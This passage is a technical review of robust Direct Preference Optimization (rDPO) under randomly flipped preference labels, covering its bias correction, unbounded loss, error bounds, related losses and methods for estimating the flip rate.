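In the top row, where the label strongly contradicts the model, the exact likelihood gives the label almost no weight, but rDPO gives it more weight than plain DPO does. The rDPO loss does not estimate whether a particular label is wrong, so it amplifies flipped labels along with genuine ones.

It is right only on average. Suppose annotators always prefer response A to response B, and the model already favors A by a margin of 4. Four labels in five are genuine and push towards A with weight 0.351. The fifth is flipped and pushes towards B with weight 1.315. The average push towards A is

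0.8 × 0.351 − 0.2 × 1.315 = 0.018,

which is DPO's weight on a clean label at this margin. Under plain DPO, the same mixture of labels would give 0.8 × 0.018 − 0.2 × 0.982 = −0.182, a pull back towards B. In general, flips reduce the average push of plain DPO by ε. Since genuine labels outnumber flipped ones, rDPO's constant has a net effect of (1 − 2ε) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = ε, which makes up the loss exactly.

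This cancellation works well when there are many labels on similar pairs. But in a small batch, or for a prompt with few similar ones in the data, there may be no genuine labels to offset a flipped one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO takes larger steps in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but argue that it still moves faster in the right direction on average because fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

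Some of that speed comes only from scale, because dividing the loss by 1 − 2ε multiplies every gradient by the same factor and does not move the minimum. Without the division, the gradient weight is (1 − 2ε)σ(−z) + ε, which ranges from ε on pairs the model gets right to 1 − ε on pairs it gets badly wrong. At a flip rate of 40%, the weight ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, so all pairs count almost equally. As ε approaches one half, the undivided loss approaches a straight line, −z/2.

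A linear loss can be used without knowing the flip rate, because uniform flips only multiply its average by 1 − 2ε. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) credits van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson with a proof that this "unhinged" loss is robust to symmetric noise. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) aims to avoid the need for noise rates by subtracting the loss on a randomly paired example and label. Wei and colleagues show that, when both recorded labels are equally common, this is equivalent to label smoothing with a rate that tends to negative infinity. For language models, a linear loss has the drawback of removing the gradient weighting that Rafailov and colleagues rely on to prevent degeneration, though rDPO also keeps little of that weighting at a high flip rate.

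### No floor under the loss

For a pair with one label, the rDPO loss has no minimum. As the margin grows, l(z) goes to zero but the term that rewards a larger margin keeps growing, so the loss falls almost linearly towards minus infinity. The gradient weight is the gap between σ(z) and a target above 1, so it never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε).

The paper's own motivation for the loss makes this easy to see. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a modified preference probability whose log-odds are still z, and chose

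σ(z)^(1 − ε) / σ(−z)^ε,

whose negative logarithm, divided by 1 − 2ε, is the rDPO loss. They note that these "probabilities" are not normalised. At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 4, the value is 2.2, and the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive, so the loss is negative (−1.32).

Plain DPO also has no finite best margin on a single label, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If a pair's margin rises at each training step by its gradient weight, after 100 steps it reaches about 4.6 under plain DPO and about 35 under rDPO with a 20% flip rate. With β at 0.1, a margin of 35 means the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 350 relative to the reference model. If the label was flipped, all of this movement is in the wrong direction.

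Several labels on the same pair make a finite minimum more likely but don't guarantee one. In the earlier example of ten labels on one preference, rDPO and the exact likelihood lack a finite best margin in the same samples, those with eight or more favorable labels. The rDPO loss levels off with eight favorable labels but falls without limit with nine or ten, which occur in 22% of samples.

Real pairs constrain each other through the model's shared parameters, so what matters is the whole dataset. Suppose the model can scale up all its margins together, as a linear model can by multiplying its weights. Add up the absolute margins over the dataset, and find the share that comes from pairs on which the model contradicts the recorded label. If that share is below ε, scaling up lowers the total rDPO loss forever. (Each unit of agreeing margin lowers the loss by ε/(1 − 2ε), each unit of contradicting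 margin raises it by (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and the two balance at a share of exactly ε.)

A model that has learned the true preferences and ignored the flips contradicts roughly a share ε of the labels, plus some on pairs where the preference is close, so it is near the edge or on the safe side of it. A model with enough parameters to fit some of the flips too can cross the edge, even when the flip rate is exactly right. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this because it holds for a fixed model averaged over fresh random flips, and a model fitted to one set of flips depends on them.

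The experiments of Wei and colleagues on a small dataset called Waveform follow this pattern closely. They compared the average loss at several negative smoothing rates, which correspond to assumed flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%:

| Assumed flip rate | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −36.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 20% | −333 | −28.4 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
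| 30% | −97 | −61,893 | −95 | 0.19 |

The average loss came close to 0.18, the value for ordinary training on clean labels, whenever the assumed flip rate matched the true one. Whenever the assumed rate was too high, the loss became very negative, because the model contradicted too few labels for the positive losses on those labels to offset the negative losses on the rest. The same can happen when the assumed rate is correct if a large network memorises the flipped labels.

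Other work on classifiers reports the problem directly. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* mentions that the corrected loss is "not always non-negative" but treats it as suitable for ordinary training. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that backward correction leads to negative average losses and overfitting when the model is flexible, as a deep network is. Lukasik and colleagues measured the resulting overconfidence on CIFAR-100. At about the right correction strength, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.27 with backward correction, 0.17 with forward correction and 0.11 with no correction. *Skeptical Deep Learning* points to two earlier sets of experiments in which forward correction was more accurate than backward correction, even though backward correction supposedly has the better theory.

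These are all image or tabular classifiers, and a language model trained briefly on preferences may behave better. But the algebra is the same, and problems seem likely with preference datasets that have one label per pair.

### Early stopping, bounded parameters and clipping

Early stopping is the simplest protection. Wei and colleagues observe that networks tend to fit the easy, correctly labelled examples first. In their experiments, warming up with the ordinary loss and then switching to negative smoothing improved results significantly. Preference training is often short anyway. In the film-review experiment of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, each run took 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step on 10,000 training pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. Each prompt also had up to six pairs built from the same four reviews, so a flipped label often conflicted with the labels of other pairs for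 that prompt. Good results under these conditions provide little evidence about what would happen after ten passes on unrelated pairs.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the parameters and the model's scores are bounded. This bounds the margins too, so the loss cannot fall without limit and a minimum exists. But if the model can fit every label, this minimum gives each pair the largest allowed margin in the recorded direction, whether or not the label was flipped. A tight bound limits the damage from flipped labels, but it also limits the margins on correctly labelled pairs. Penalising large weights has a similar effect without a hard limit.

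*SIGUA* describes a non-negative version of backward correction that replaces a negative loss with zero, which stops the gradient on that example. It then proposes a more aggressive version that reverses the gradient instead. Even the milder version is drastic for rDPO when applied to single pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss crosses zero at a margin of 0.97, so pairs above that margin contribute no gradient, while flipped pairs with margins below −0.97 still have a gradient weight above 1. Clipping therefore makes the loss biased. It also caps margins more strictly than cDPO, the smoothed loss that rDPO was meant to improve on, whose gradient doesn't reach zero until a margin of 1.39.

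Watching the average over the whole training set makes more sense. That average estimates the clean DPO loss, which cannot be negative. A value slightly below zero could be chance, but one that keeps falling suggests that the model is fitting flipped labels or that the assumed rate is too high. Such a fall is a good reason to stop training. A user who wants to train longer could switch to the exact likelihood. The model may still memorise flipped labels, but the gradient fades as it does.

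### Rewards, other losses and rankings

The same two equations can be solved for any loss on pairs, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues list several extensions. The most direct applies the method to the separate reward model used in ordinary human-feedback training, replacing the margin with the difference between the two predicted rewards and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. The resulting loss also has no lower bound, so a flexible reward model can drive reward differences up indefinitely.

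How the correction behaves for other losses depends on their shape:

| Base loss | Used in | Convex after correction | Bounded below after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO, reward models | Yes | No |
| Squared | IPO | Yes | Yes |
| Hinge | SLiC | No | No |
| Probit | Thurstone preference model | No | No |

Natarajan and colleagues give a simple condition for convexity: the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss is convex and has the same curvature for both labels at any given score. The logistic loss satisfies this, and rDPO's curvature is identical to DPO's, since the two differ by a straight line. (This is convexity in the margin. The loss is still non-convex in the parameters of a neural network.)

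IPO, whose squared error has a finite target margin of one half, comes out best. Correcting (z − ½)² gives

z² − z / (1 − 2ε) + ¼,

a parabola with its minimum at z = 1/(2 − 4ε). At a flip rate of 20%, the target moves from 0.50 to 0.83. A memorised flip then ends up at −0.83, which is wrong but not disastrous. Apart from an overall scale and a constant, this is IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the same adjustment that undoes uniform flips in plain IPO. Anyone who already tunes β for IPO is therefore searching over its robust versions without knowing it.

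The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is the basis of SLiC, another method for training on preference pairs. Its gradient is normally zero once the margin z exceeds 1. After correction for a flip rate of 20%, the gradient pushes the margin up with weight 1.33 when z is below −1, 1.67 when it is between −1 and 1, and 0.33 at every value above 1. The rise from 1.33 to 1.67 makes the corrected loss non-convex. For linear models, Natarajan and colleagues prove that one can instead minimise the largest convex function lying below the average corrected loss, though they say this function is difficult to compute in general.

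The probit model replaces the logistic function σ with the cumulative normal distribution. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues expect similar guarantees for it, because its log-likelihood is strongly concave on any bounded range. The correction is still unbiased, but it subtracts a curved term, whereas the logistic correction adds a linear one. At large margins the corrected loss falls roughly with the square of the margin, so the push toward larger margins grows as the model becomes more confident. The corrected loss is therefore no longer convex, and a proof of the guarantees would have to account for this.

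For rankings of more than two responses, let N be the number of possible rankings, and suppose that with probability ε the recorded ranking is one of the other N − 1, chosen at random. Their corrected loss for a recorded ranking π is

[(N − 1 − ε) L(π) − ε × (sum of L over all other rankings)] / [(1 − ε)N − 1],

where L is the usual ranking loss. The formula is right: its coefficients are the entries of the inverse of the matrix of error probabilities, and at N = 2 it reduces to rDPO. With three responses and a 20% error rate, the recorded ranking has a weight of 1.26 and each of the other five has −0.05.

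However, the ranking loss is unbiased only if all wrong rankings are equally likely. This is implausible for human annotators, because it means that one who errs is as likely to reverse the whole list as to swap two neighbours. Other error patterns require estimating the full matrix of error probabilities and then inverting it. The sum over rankings also takes a lot of computation for long lists, as eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings.

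## What is proved when the flip rate is known

The rDPO loss is unbiased only for a model fixed in advance, so proving that minimising it on flipped labels yields a good model requires a further argument. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give one for a simplified type of language model, assuming that the user knows the flip rate exactly.

### The error bound

The clearest result is for log-linear policies. Each response a to a prompt s has a fixed list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the response's probability under the model is proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), where θ is a vector of d trainable parameters. Let θ* be the parameters of the ideal model, which has the highest reward after the penalty for drift is subtracted. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the rDPO loss on n pairs with randomly flipped labels.

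For each pair, let x be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let E be the root mean square of x·(θ̂ − θ*) over the training pairs. If the pairs determine every parameter, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ C / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here C is a universal constant, β is the usual DPO coefficient, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the margins the model is allowed to have. If the pairs leave some combination of parameters undetermined, the bound gains a term of order B√(d/n), where B is the largest allowed length of θ.

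E is the typical error in the log-ratio gap between two responses, so βE is the typical error in the margin. The bound on E shrinks like √(d/n), as in most regression problems, and flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0, the result applies to plain DPO on clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues say nobody had proved such a bound for plain DPO before.

The factor 1/γ can be very large. The slope of σ is ¼ at a margin of zero and falls quickly on either side, so 1/γ is 22 if margins can reach 3, 405 if they can reach 6, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The proof uses the smallest allowed slope for every pair, so its bound is loose when most margins are small.

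### Why the bound holds

Multiplying the rDPO loss by 1 − 2ε simplifies the gradient without moving the minimum. Let y be 1 if the recorded label favors the first response and 0 otherwise, and let q be the model's probability that y = 1, accounting for flips. The gradient is then −β times the average of (y − q)x over the pairs.

At θ*, q is the true probability of a recorded 1, so y − q averages to zero. Plain DPO uses the clean probability p in place of q, so on flipped labels its gradient at θ* has a non-zero average, which more data cannot remove.

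On any finite dataset, the rDPO gradient at θ* isn't exactly zero. Each y − q lies between −1 and 1 and the labels are independent, so the scatter of the average shrinks like 1/√n in each direction. Rescaling each of the d directions by how much the features vary along it, then combining them, gives a gradient of size about β√(d/n).

Because the loss is curved, a small gradient at θ* implies a small parameter error. The gradient is zero at the minimum and, again after rescaling, changes at a rate of at least γβ²(1 − 2ε) as one moves away. The distance from θ* to the minimum is therefore at most the size of the gradient at θ* divided by this rate, which gives the bound. The factor 1 − 2ε comes from the curvature, because flips flatten the loss but don't change the limit on the gradient's scatter. This step relies on the convexity of the rDPO loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to the exact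 noisy likelihood, whose loss is convex only above a certain margin.

### Variance and the price in data

One can also see the cost of flips in the loss itself. For a pair whose clean label has margin z, the rDPO loss takes only two values, R(z) if the label is genuine and R(−z) if it was flipped. Since l(−z) − l(z) = z, they differ by

R(−z) − R(z) = z + 2εz/(1 − 2ε) = z/(1 − 2ε).

A quantity that takes two values with probabilities 1 − ε and ε has a variance of ε(1 − ε) times their squared difference, so

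Var = ε(1 − ε)z² / (1 − 2ε)².

At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 2, the corrected loss has a standard deviation of 1.33, about ten times its average of 0.13. Estimating that average to within a tenth of its value would take about 11,000 such pairs.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance of the loss before the division by 1 − 2ε stays bounded as the flip rate rises. This is true but a little misleading, because the undivided loss also flattens. At a flip rate of 40%, the variance is 0.24z² before the division and 6z² after it.

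The gradient is also noisy. Flipped labels give its push towards the truly preferred response a variance of ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² at every margin. At a flip rate of 20%, the standard deviation is 0.67, while the average push at a margin of 4 is only 0.018.

To reach a given error, the bound requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, the same factor as for detecting a single weak preference:

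| Flip rate | Error bound multiplied by | Pairs needed, by the bound | Clean pairs that 10,000 noisy pairs are worth | Labels needed for one preference with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times | 6,400 | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 times | 3,600 | 5.9 times |
| 30% | 2.50 | 6.3 times | 1,600 | 16 times |
| 40% | 5.00 | 25 times | 400 | 68 times |

The last column shows why one should treat this factor as a minimum. It comes from a direct calculation for a single preference with many labels, where the extra cost of estimating the margin is

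1 + ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)].

This equals 1/(1 − 2ε)² when p is one half and is larger for any other p. When a preference is strong, clean labels nearly always agree, so a modest number of them is enough to estimate the margin well. Flips remove that advantage. The proof does not reflect this difference because it allows for the same scatter in clean and noisy labels.

A different loss is unlikely to avoid the extra error that flipped labels cause. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) studies linear reward models trained on labels flipped at a known rate to protect annotators' privacy. It proves a lower bound on the error of any method, and the upper bound for its own estimator matches it up to a factor of about 1/γ, which depends on the largest margin. The upper bound's dependence on the flip rate is therefore close to the best possible, but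 its dependence on the largest margin may not be.

### From parameter error to lost reward

A user cares about the quality of the responses, not about θ. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues connect the two in a chain of inequalities. If no response has a reward above r_max, two models' average rewards differ by at most r_max times a distance between their response distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance by the square root of a constant times the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the squared parameter error, with each direction weighted by how much the features vary when a model of this class generates the responses. The result is

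lost reward ≤ r_max × √(κ/2) × (parameter error).

The number κ compares how much the features vary under any policy in the class with how much they vary under the SFT model, in the direction where the comparison is worst. If κ is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose the SFT model's responses to a prompt all have about the same length. The labels then contain almost no information about how much annotators value length, so the estimated weight on length could be far off without affecting the fit. The error matters when the trained model starts to write much longer or shorter responses. More pairs from the same SFT model don't help if their responses still don't vary in length.

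A low β also increases the effect of margin errors on the response probabilities. For a given group of annotators, the true margins are fixed, and the bound on margin errors doesn't depend on β. But the model's log-ratios are margins divided by β, so the same margin error changes them more when β is small.

The bound describes how errors scale but is useless for predicting their size. Even with good coverage, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues expect κ to grow in proportion to d. With d = κ = 100, which is tiny for a language model, β = 0.1, margins of up to 3 and 20% of labels flipped, guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of r_max takes about 68 billion pairs if the unspecified constant is 1.

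The guarantee is also one-sided. It measures average reward without the penalty for drift, but the ideal model is the best one with the penalty included. A model that drifts too far can therefore have a higher average reward than the ideal model and show no loss.

### Neural policies

The general theorem covers policies in which a neural network computes the score of each response. It assumes that the scores, their gradients and their second derivatives are bounded, and it adds a term of order

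B × √(α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B),

where α₁ limits the gradients and α₂ the second derivatives. For log-linear policies α₂ is zero and the term vanishes. For a neural network it stays the same however many pairs one collects, and it grows with the flip rate.

The leftover term comes from the curvature step. When scores are nonlinear in the parameters, the second derivative of the loss gains a part that can be negative, and the proof subtracts its worst-case value. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that rDPO converges to the right language model, though it doesn't show that rDPO fails on neural networks either. Parameter error is a poor target for neural networks anyway, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but leaves the model the same. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues say that similar reasoning extends the reward bound to neural policies, but they only outline the argument.

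### Later bounds

The abstract of the rDPO paper states that the loss of reward shrinks like 1/√n, given good coverage. The general version of the bound also has a term that shrinks like 1/n^¼, and halving that term takes 16 times as much data instead of four. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) quotes the slower rate as the result for rDPO and proves a rate of 1/√n under the same random flips. Zhou, Wu and Orabona rewrite DPO with a log-linear policy as ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, so they can use one error estimate for DPO and for separate reward models. They also cover an adversary who inspects the data before choosing which labels to corrupt.

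The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the slow term drops out when the sample is large enough. The term comes from a margin that the proof adds in case the sampled pairs cover the features less well than the SFT model does on average. The theorem already assumes that the SFT model varies in every feature direction, so a large enough sample will too.

For neural policies there is more to gain. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, criticise rDPO for the error that never vanishes and claim a rate of 1/√n for general classes of policy under the same flips. Their method makes two changes. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

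[2σ(z) − 1 − y/(1 − 2ε)]²,

where y is now +1 or −1 for the recorded preference. The division makes the average of the noisy target equal to that of the clean label, the same idea as in rDPO. But 2σ(z) − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss has both a floor and a ceiling: 0.44 and 7.1 at a flip rate of 20%. Memorising a flip therefore cannot lower it forever. The second change adds the probability ratio itself to each log-ratio in the margin, which makes it much more costly for a response to become far more likely than under the reference model. With this change, the data need to cover only the responses of the policy one wants to match, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy in the class.

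Using a squared loss on σ(z) gives up convexity, because the loss is flat at both ends. The guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest loss, which gradient descent on a large network may not find. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends DPO against an adversary who may reverse a limited number of labels. As recently as October 2026, it proved its results only for log-linear policies and left other models to future work.

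### What is proved for uncorrected DPO

Im and Li reach a more favorable conclusion about losses that don't correct for flipped labels. They assume that the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer, that the internal representations are unit vectors, that the answers are single tokens, and that clean labels have no Bradley-Terry randomness. The learner trains only the last layer, for a limited time.

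Let N be the number of pairs, d the dimension of the representation (not the number of parameters, as above) and k a measure of how tight the clusters are. If the flip rate is below one half by at least a multiple of ((2 + k)/k)√(log N / N), the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp(−dk² / (5(2 + k))).

In 512 dimensions, the number used in the simulations, the exponent is −34 at k = 1. At k = 1/8 it is only −0.75, so the bound is almost uninformative.

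Flips do so little damage here because training is short. All margins start at zero, so every pair has equal weight in the first update, which points along the average of the labelled representations. Random flips shorten this average by a factor of 1 − 2ε but don't change its direction, apart from sampling noise. The limit on training time keeps the model close to this first direction, and which answer it ranks higher depends only on direction.

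The corrections hardly matter at this stage. At a margin of zero and a flip rate of 40%, the gradient weight is 0.5 in DPO, 2.5 in rDPO, and 0.1 in both cDPO and the exact likelihood. But each loss gives every pair the same weight, so the four gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size, which is like changing the learning rate.

Im and Li show that the average error approaches 50% nearly linearly as the flip rate ε approaches one half. This follows from symmetry, since reversing every label reverses every prediction, so the error rates at ε and 1 − ε add up to 1.

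The two theorems don't conflict, because they answer different questions:

| | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | Im and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | rDPO with the exact flip rate | DPO, IPO or SLiC, uncorrected |
| Training | To the minimum of the loss | A limited number of steps |
| Data | Bradley-Terry choices between responses from the SFT model | Two clusters of prompts, one-token answers |
| What becomes small | Error in the size of margins, lost reward | Share of new pairs in the wrong order |

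If flips are uniform and labels are plentiful, uncorrected DPO eventually orders nearly all pairs correctly, but its margins are far too small. Im and Li leave the comparison with noise-robust losses to future work.

Their formal conditions are much stricter than the informal summary suggests. One requires the two cluster directions to be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite. Another limits how far apart the directions may be for a given sample size, so meeting both conditions takes more than 26 billion pairs. The second condition is probably an artefact of the proof, because greater separation should make the task easier. But the measurements are also far from meeting the first. For Llama-3.1-8B, on the better-separated of the two behaviors tested, the reported distances imply an angle of about 8 degrees, if all of them use the same scale.

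The experiments give more support to the theory than its conditions do. Simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples showed the predicted pattern, as did full fine-tuning of Llama. Across three Llama models, those with better-separated clusters also tolerated more flips, with the instruction-tuned 8B model doing best and a 3B model worst. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and considering a robust loss if it is low, which seems sensible and takes little effort.

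### How well the assumptions fit a large model

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a log-linear policy, with the last layer's weights as θ and everything below as fixed features. This is exact for one-token responses. A longer response has a separate normalising term at each token, which depends on the weights and the preceding tokens, so these terms don't cancel between two different responses. Training only the last layer on longer responses therefore still falls under the neural theorem, with its leftover error.

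Full fine-tuning also has far too many parameters for the bound to be useful. GPT-2 large has about 774 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs, so the factor √(d/n) alone is about 280, and the bound is much larger than the maximum possible reward. A more hopeful reading is that brief fine-tuning changes a network only slightly, so its scores are roughly linear in the changes, and that the data constrain far fewer than 774 million directions. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

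One can always satisfy the assumption of bounded parameters by imposing a limit, but few people do so in practice, and any limit wide enough not to interfere with training makes γ tiny. The coverage argument also assumes that both responses in each pair come from the SFT model. This holds when developers sample their own pairs, but not for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several models.

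The assumptions about noise are the hardest to satisfy outside an experiment. The proof assumes that q is the true probability of each recorded label, which requires uniform flips and the exact rate. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold under unequal flip rates, with the average rate in place of ε, because their proof bounds only the number of flipped labels. That seems right if the rates are unrelated to the representations. If flips are concentrated in one part of a cluster, they can rotate the average vector as well as shorten it. For rDPO, if q is wrong, the gradient no longer averages zero at θ*, and the model converges to different parameters no matter how much data one collects.

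## When the flip rate is wrong or unknown

Outside an experiment, users rarely know the flip rate, so they have to guess the value used in the loss. How much a wrong guess hurts depends on the loss and on whether the guess is too high or too low.

### Where each loss settles with the wrong rate

With unlimited labels, rDPO settles at the average of its targets, now calculated with the assumed rate e in place of ε. If a share q of the labels favors one response, this average is

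σ(z) = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

The share q depends on the true flip rate ε. Writing it out in terms of the clean preference p gives

σ(z) − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e).

Flipped labels multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the true flip rate. The correction divides that distance by 1 − 2e, where e is the assumed rate, so the two cancel only if e equals ε. Maximizing the exact noisy likelihood gives the same σ(z), because it fits e + (1 − 2e)σ(z) to the observed share q.

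Suppose that p is 0.9 and 10% of the labels flip, so that q is 0.82. The table shows where each loss settles, with margins in brackets:

| Assumed rate e | rDPO and exact likelihood | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.820 (1.52) | 0.820 (1.52) |
| 0.05 | 0.856 (1.78) | 0.788 (1.31) |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.900 (2.20) | 0.756 (1.13) |
| 0.15 | 0.957 (3.11) | 0.724 (0.96) |
| 0.20 | no finite optimum | 0.692 (0.81) |

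At an assumed flip rate of 0.2, the rDPO formula gives a probability of 1.03. No margin produces a probability above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

If the assumed flip rate e is lower than the true rate, the loss only partly corrects for the flipped labels. The resulting margin is always finite and lies between the margin plain DPO would give and the intended margin. With e = 0.05, this preference gets 81% of its intended margin.

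Overestimating the flip rate is worse than underestimating it. The finite optimum disappears once the assumed rate e reaches 1 − q, the share of labels that go against the majority. This share approaches the true rate ε as preferences become more certain, so even a small overestimate removes the optimum for the strongest preferences. With a true rate of 10%, assuming 12% removes the optimum for preferences above 0.975, assuming 15% removes it above 0.94, and assuming 20% removes it above 0.875. These are the clearest comparisons in the dataset and the easiest for the model to learn.

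The exact likelihood has no finite optimum in these cases either, but the margin grows more slowly under it. Suppose the margin in the example rises at each training step by the average push from its labels. With e at 0.2, the margin after 1,000 steps is about 37 under rDPO and about 5 under the exact likelihood, because the exact likelihood's gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

Overestimating the flip rate also makes rDPO fail on whole datasets, even when the model memorises nothing. The total loss can fall without limit once the pairs that contradict the model make up less than a fraction e of the total margin, where e is the assumed flip rate. If e is well above the true rate ε, this can happen even to a model that has learned the true preferences and ignored every flip, which fits the very negative losses on the Waveform dataset.

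cDPO reacts in the opposite way. A higher rate always shrinks its margins further, so an overestimate makes the model too cautious but never unstable. If the goal is to recover the clean preference from plentiful labels, the best rate for cDPO is zero, whatever the true flip rate.

With unlimited labels, none of these errors reverses a preference if e and ε are both below one half. But when the flip rate is uncertain, setting rDPO's rate near the bottom of the plausible range is safer than setting it in the middle.

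### Different flip rates can fit the same labels

The flip rate is hard to find because flips and close calls both make labels disagree. Suppose 74% of the labels on a pair favor one response. The clean preference for that response is 74% if no labels are flipped, 90% if 20% are flipped, and 100% if 26% are flipped. Every flip rate from zero to 26% fits these labels perfectly with a matching clean preference. Collecting more labels would make the 74% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these rates is correct.

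In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) give different weights to labels that favor the first response and labels that favor the second. They show that weighted DPO recovers the clean preference if the logarithm of the weight ratio equals the clean log-odds minus the observed log-odds. When q is 0.74, the observed log-odds are 1.05. The required log ratio is then zero if no labels were flipped, 1.15 if 20% were, and infinite if 26% were. As they point out, nobody can compute the required weights in practice, because the clean preference is unknown.

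Repeated labels on the same pair set an upper limit on a uniform flip rate. If 95% of a large number of labels on one pair agree, the flip rate cannot be above 5%, because a higher rate would produce more disagreement even on the most obvious pair. Estimating the rate itself requires additional knowledge or assumptions.

One way to estimate ε may be to find pairs where the preferred answer is certain. If p is 1, only flips cause disagreement, so 1 − q equals ε.

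Another way to estimate the flip rate is to assume a shape for the choice curve, which links reward differences to preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats C equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. In the earlier example with three responses, A beat B in 86.2% of recorded labels, B beat C in 86.2% and A beat C in 89.8%. Correcting these shares for flips gives log-odds that add up only if the flip rate is 10%. Measuring the share for A over C to within about a percentage point takes about 900 labels, and gives the flip rate to about the same precision.

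However, this estimate relies on the assumed curve being correct. Annotators whose certainty grows slowly with the reward difference could produce the same three shares without any flips, and the calculation would still give 10%. Making e a trainable parameter of the exact likelihood has the same weakness. It also has a worse one in large models, because a network that can fit every label individually maximizes the likelihood by setting e to zero and making the margins enormous, which treats every flip as a genuine preference.

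The remaining option is to use a subset of the data whose labels someone has verified. This requires the fewest assumptions about annotators, but getting a second opinion on a label doesn't always verify it, as the estimates below show.

### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is with control pairs, which are comparisons with an obvious answer, such as "blue" against "green" for the color of the sky. The developer mixes them in with the ordinary pairs and counts how often the recorded label is wrong. With 400 control pairs and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. This takes little extra labeling, but the control pairs must be included when the data is first collected. The estimate also assumes that flips are as common on control pairs as on ordinary ones, which is true if a script swaps columns at random but doubtful if the flips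 come from tired annotators.

Image classification researchers call an example that certainly belongs to its class an anchor point, and look for such examples in data they already have. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* trains a network on the noisy labels, uses the examples that the network assigns most confidently to each class as anchor points, and estimates the flip probabilities from the network's predictions for them. For preferences, one would train a model with plain DPO and look at its most confident predictions on held-out pairs. If some pairs have a certain answer and the model has converged, those predictions should be close to 1 − ε.

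This estimate needs no new labels, but it is fragile. If the strongest preference in the data is only 0.95 and the true flip rate is 10%, at most 86% of the labels for any pair favor the same response, so the estimated rate is 14%. Stopping training early also makes the estimate too high. If the largest held-out margin is 2 at that point, the estimate is 12% even when every label is clean. Overestimating the rate is the dangerous error for rDPO. An overconfident model makes the estimate too low.

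Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, use a small clean dataset instead of searching for anchor points. They estimate the transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example of one clean class carries each recorded label. For uniform preference flips, it has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε elsewhere. Their method has two steps:

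1. Train a classifier to predict the noisy labels.
2. For each class, average its predictions over clean examples of that class. These averages form one row of the matrix.

They repeat the second step throughout training because their method also corrects labels, which changes the remaining noise. This adds only modest computation, since the noisy and clean classifiers share all but their last layer. Part of their error bound depends on K, the number of clean examples per class. It limits the chance that an estimated entry is off by more than t to 2exp(−2t²K), so getting within five percentage points with 95% probability takes about 740 clean examples per class, before counting any error in the noisy classifier.

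The method also assumes that the clean and noisy labels are independent once one knows the example. This is reasonable for photographs of cats, where the image practically determines the class. It fails for close preferences. Suppose every pair has p = 0.9 and the flip rate is 10%. A perfect noisy classifier gives the usual winner a probability of 0.82. But in one pair out of ten the clean label favors the other response, to which the classifier gives only 0.18. The average probability for the clean label is

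0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756,

so the estimated flip rate is 24%, more than twice the true one.

Re-checking a sample by hand has the same problem if the checker simply gives a fresh opinion. In this example, a second annotator who never makes mistakes would disagree with 24% of the recorded labels, and would still disagree with 18% if none had been flipped. A re-check measures the flip rate only if the checker can establish what the original annotator meant to choose, or if the sample contains only clear cases.

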